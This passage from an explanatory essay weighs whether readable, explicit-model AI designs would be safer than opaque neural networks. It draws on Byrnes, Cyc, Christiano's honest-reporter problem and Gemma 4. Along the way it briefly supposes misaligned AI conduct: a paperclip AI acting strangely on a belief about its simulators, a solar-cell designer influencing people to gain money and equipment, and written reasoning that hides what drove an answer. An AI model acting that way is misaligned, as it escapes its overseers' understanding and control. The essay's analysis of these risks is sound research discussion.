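Wyeth also doubts that a short program would be safer just because it is short. Transformers are already trained on a simple objective, predicting the next token, but the trained model could still end up pursuing something else. So could a system that grew from a more elegant program. Wyeth nevertheless expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, because designers could choose objectives more wisely. A commenter adds that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures, such as an AI that can be manipulated with tiny chances of enormous rewards, though a safe design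 would have to rule out all failures.

### The record of methods that scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods based on human knowledge. 1a3orn makes a similar observation about networks of many simple, uniform units. Engineers spent years on specialised systems for translation, transcription and image recognition, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years. All intelligent animals also use such networks.

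A commenter on Byrnes's post thinks this was bound to happen. Images and sounds reach a computer as large arrays of numbers, the system has to weigh many pieces of evidence in complicated ways, and the result is a set of probabilities. The commenter argues that any program that does all this will look much like a giant matrix. But a large Bayesian network fits the same description, so the argument supports large numerical models in general more than it supports neural networks.

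Sutton's essay names both search and learning as methods that scale, and search is fairly easy to read. The record is therefore strong evidence against hand-written knowledge but weaker evidence against explicit inference. Explicit models are hard to scale for a different reason, which is that exact inference can become infeasible and even sparse connections greatly increase the compute needed for training. No explicit probabilistic model has yet matched language models at general text, so anyone who expects one to is relying on methods that don't exist yet.

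### Restricting how a system is built

The best argument on the other side comes from computer security. A commenter replied to Byrnes that engineers make a complex system secure by restricting how they build it, and that building it by arbitrary methods and trying to secure it afterwards usually fails.

The Collatz conjecture shows why. It concerns a loop that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have confirmed that every starting number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1, but the commenter pointed out that mathematicians had not proved it for all numbers. Someone who finds this loop in a program therefore can't be sure that the program always stops. A programmer who limits the loop to 1,000 repetitions can be sure that it stops, without solving the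 conjecture. Byrnes found this reply helpful and added that avoiding security flaws in your own code is much easier than ruling them out in an unfamiliar program.

*Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Sceptics should be able to verify that these systems are secure, not just observe that nothing seems to have gone wrong so far. Grosse concludes that this will require systems many orders of magnitude smaller and more use of formal methods, which prove properties of programs mathematically.

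This is a good reason to want AI built under restrictions, but it does not show that a powerful AI can satisfy them. Nuclear command systems can be small because their job is narrow. A restriction also guarantees only the property it targets. The limit of 1,000 repetitions ensures that the program stops, but its answer may still be wrong.

### A readable procedure around unreadable facts

A less demanding hope is that people could read how a system learns and decides, even if they could not read everything it knows. One commenter imagines a system with one module that forms beliefs, a second that chooses actions, and an explicit objective that scores the results. Researchers could then prove things about each module or run experiments on it. Before language models, some alignment theorists assumed that advanced AI would be divided in roughly this way. Language models have no such division,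 because training puts their knowledge and reasoning into the same weights.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had a readable procedure. It considered possible sequences of moves, and a neural network estimated how promising each position was. *Limits to Legibility* points out that AlphaGo could therefore show "part of its reasoning to you, but not the most important part", and compares the network's estimate to a feeling based on a huge number of past games. A person could follow the sequence of moves and still not know why the final position was good.

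An AI can also behave unexpectedly when people can read its objective but not the facts it has learned. Suppose its stated objective is to make paperclips, and its world model includes the belief that it is in a simulation whose owners will make paperclips if it does something strange. It might then do the strange thing, although nobody changed its objective. An objective that refers to people or diamonds also has to specify which of the model's learned variables represent them, which is the problem that Christiano and colleagues could not solve. Separating the procedure from the facts reduces how much people have to read, but they still have to read the facts that the objective depends on.

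### If AI does the writing

AI could make explicit models much cheaper to write than they were for Lenat. Wong and colleagues already had a language model write a new probabilistic program for each story. If a language model needed 2,000 tokens to write and check one statement, at $5 per million tokens, each statement would cost one cent, and 30 million would cost $300,000 instead of $200 million. At ten seconds per statement, 100 people could review them all in about five months.

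Reviewers who approve every statement can still miss how the statements interact. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. It contained the correct rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had added the rule that a statue has to keep its shape. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, but it has no comparable way to check whether 30 million statements about everyday life are true and complete.

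Lenat and Marcus suggest using language models and logical systems to check each other. A user should be suspicious if a language model makes a claim that no logical argument supports, or if a logical system reaches a conclusion that hardly ever appears in human writing. This could catch the statue mistake, but not errors that both systems share.

There is also a commercial obstacle. A language model that can write an explicit model can often answer the question directly. A company would need a reason to pay for the extra step, such as better answers, a customer who wants to check them, or a legal requirement.

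### What people are building in 2026

Companies publish few details of their strongest models, but models with public weights show the general direction. Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* describes a family of transformers. One version has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, because it activates a few of its many "experts" at a time. This saves computation, but the experts are also neural networks, and what each one does is learned in training.

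Most Gemma 4 models use a separate network to process images before passing the result to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version instead sends patches of the image almost directly into a single transformer, which responds faster and lets engineers fine-tune the whole model at once. This design is the opposite of training each part for a stated job, and it removes a boundary that might have helped people understand how the model works.

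Gemma 4 can also write out its reasoning in readable text before it answers. Byrnes counts such reasoning, along with the human concepts that language models learn, as a possible safety advantage over new kinds of AI. However, the text is an output of the network, so it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

Explicit probabilistic models remain common in narrower tasks. 5G phones correct transmission errors with simplified forms of belief propagation on a factor graph. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic models to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Scientists and statisticians write models in languages such as Stan. In these cases people agree on what most of the variables mean, and in the phone and forensic models the variables are few or follow a fixed pattern.

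The law sometimes requires a decision to be open to inspection. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This is easy with a scorecard that adds points for income and past payments, but the rule does not ban opaque models, and lenders can use a separate method to explain their decisions. A court may also require access to a program's code, even if the program uses an explicit model. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program based on an explicit probabilistic model that the defence could not inspect without the code.

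These rules could keep readable models in use for lending and forensics, where such models often lose little or no accuracy. The rules give companies a much weaker reason to build general AI this way. One commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that if opaque systems are likely to be deadly and readable ones are not, people should agree to use the readable ones even if they work worse. Another replied that readable systems would probably never work well enough, and that a permanent worldwide halt is the realistic way to avoid the danger. Either plan would need an agreement among competitors who would all gain by breaking it.

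### Surveys and forecasts

Many researchers expect AI to need more than larger neural networks. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. In the accompanying survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and symbols.

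According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 475 people responded to the survey; 67% were academics and only 19% worked for companies. They answered by early 2025, before current models existed. Neural and symbolic methods can work together, as when a neural network writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue for combinations of this general kind and against relying on scale alone. But an opaque neural part can do most of the processing in a combined system, so the survey results don't imply that future AI will be transparent.

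Forecasters expect little change in the short term. In response to a 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, they give a 98% chance that transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Only 19 people contributed to the forecast, and it doesn't cover later years.

### Whether the format matters for alignment

Byrnes thinks the choice between a graph and a set of weights matters much less for alignment than people assume. An AI needs to distinguish advice from manipulation, and creative solutions from cheating. An engineer who knows that the AI stores its knowledge as a graph still does not know how to make it respect these distinctions. To test this without building anything, Byrnes suggests assuming that the AI's model of the world is a Bayesian network and trying to solve alignment from there. He expects the assumption to help very little.

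A researcher who wants to work out how intelligence functions disagreed, arguing that if engineers understood how a system searches for plans, they could limit how far ahead it looks. They might also give it only the concepts it needs for a task, so that it could design a solar cell without thinking about human psychology. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how much planning is too much, since a dangerous plan might be simpler than the intended one. He also thinks an AI trying to design the best solar cell would have a reason to think about people, because influencing them could get it more money and equipment for experiments.

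The researcher also argued that ordinary program code is easier to analyse than a neural network. Byrnes accepts that it is somewhat easier, but doubts that short, clean programs are the right comparison. For image recognition, he would compare a network of 100 million weights with five million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names.

Byrnes even worries that a more structured design could make matters worse. If it needed far less computing power, many more groups could run powerful AI, making AI harder to govern. It might also improve faster and depend less on human concepts than language models do. These concerns apply to designs that succeed by being more efficient, and much less to sparse transformers, which are more readable but need far more computing power to train.

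Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor was a Bayesian network and still found no reliable way to make the reporter honest, which supports Byrnes's main point. But the format can matter a lot when engineers can state exactly what they want. The sprinkler controller's verifier could calculate the chance of a wet pavement only because it had an explicit model with a variable for wetness. Nobody has yet written down a variable for manipulation that a verifier could check.
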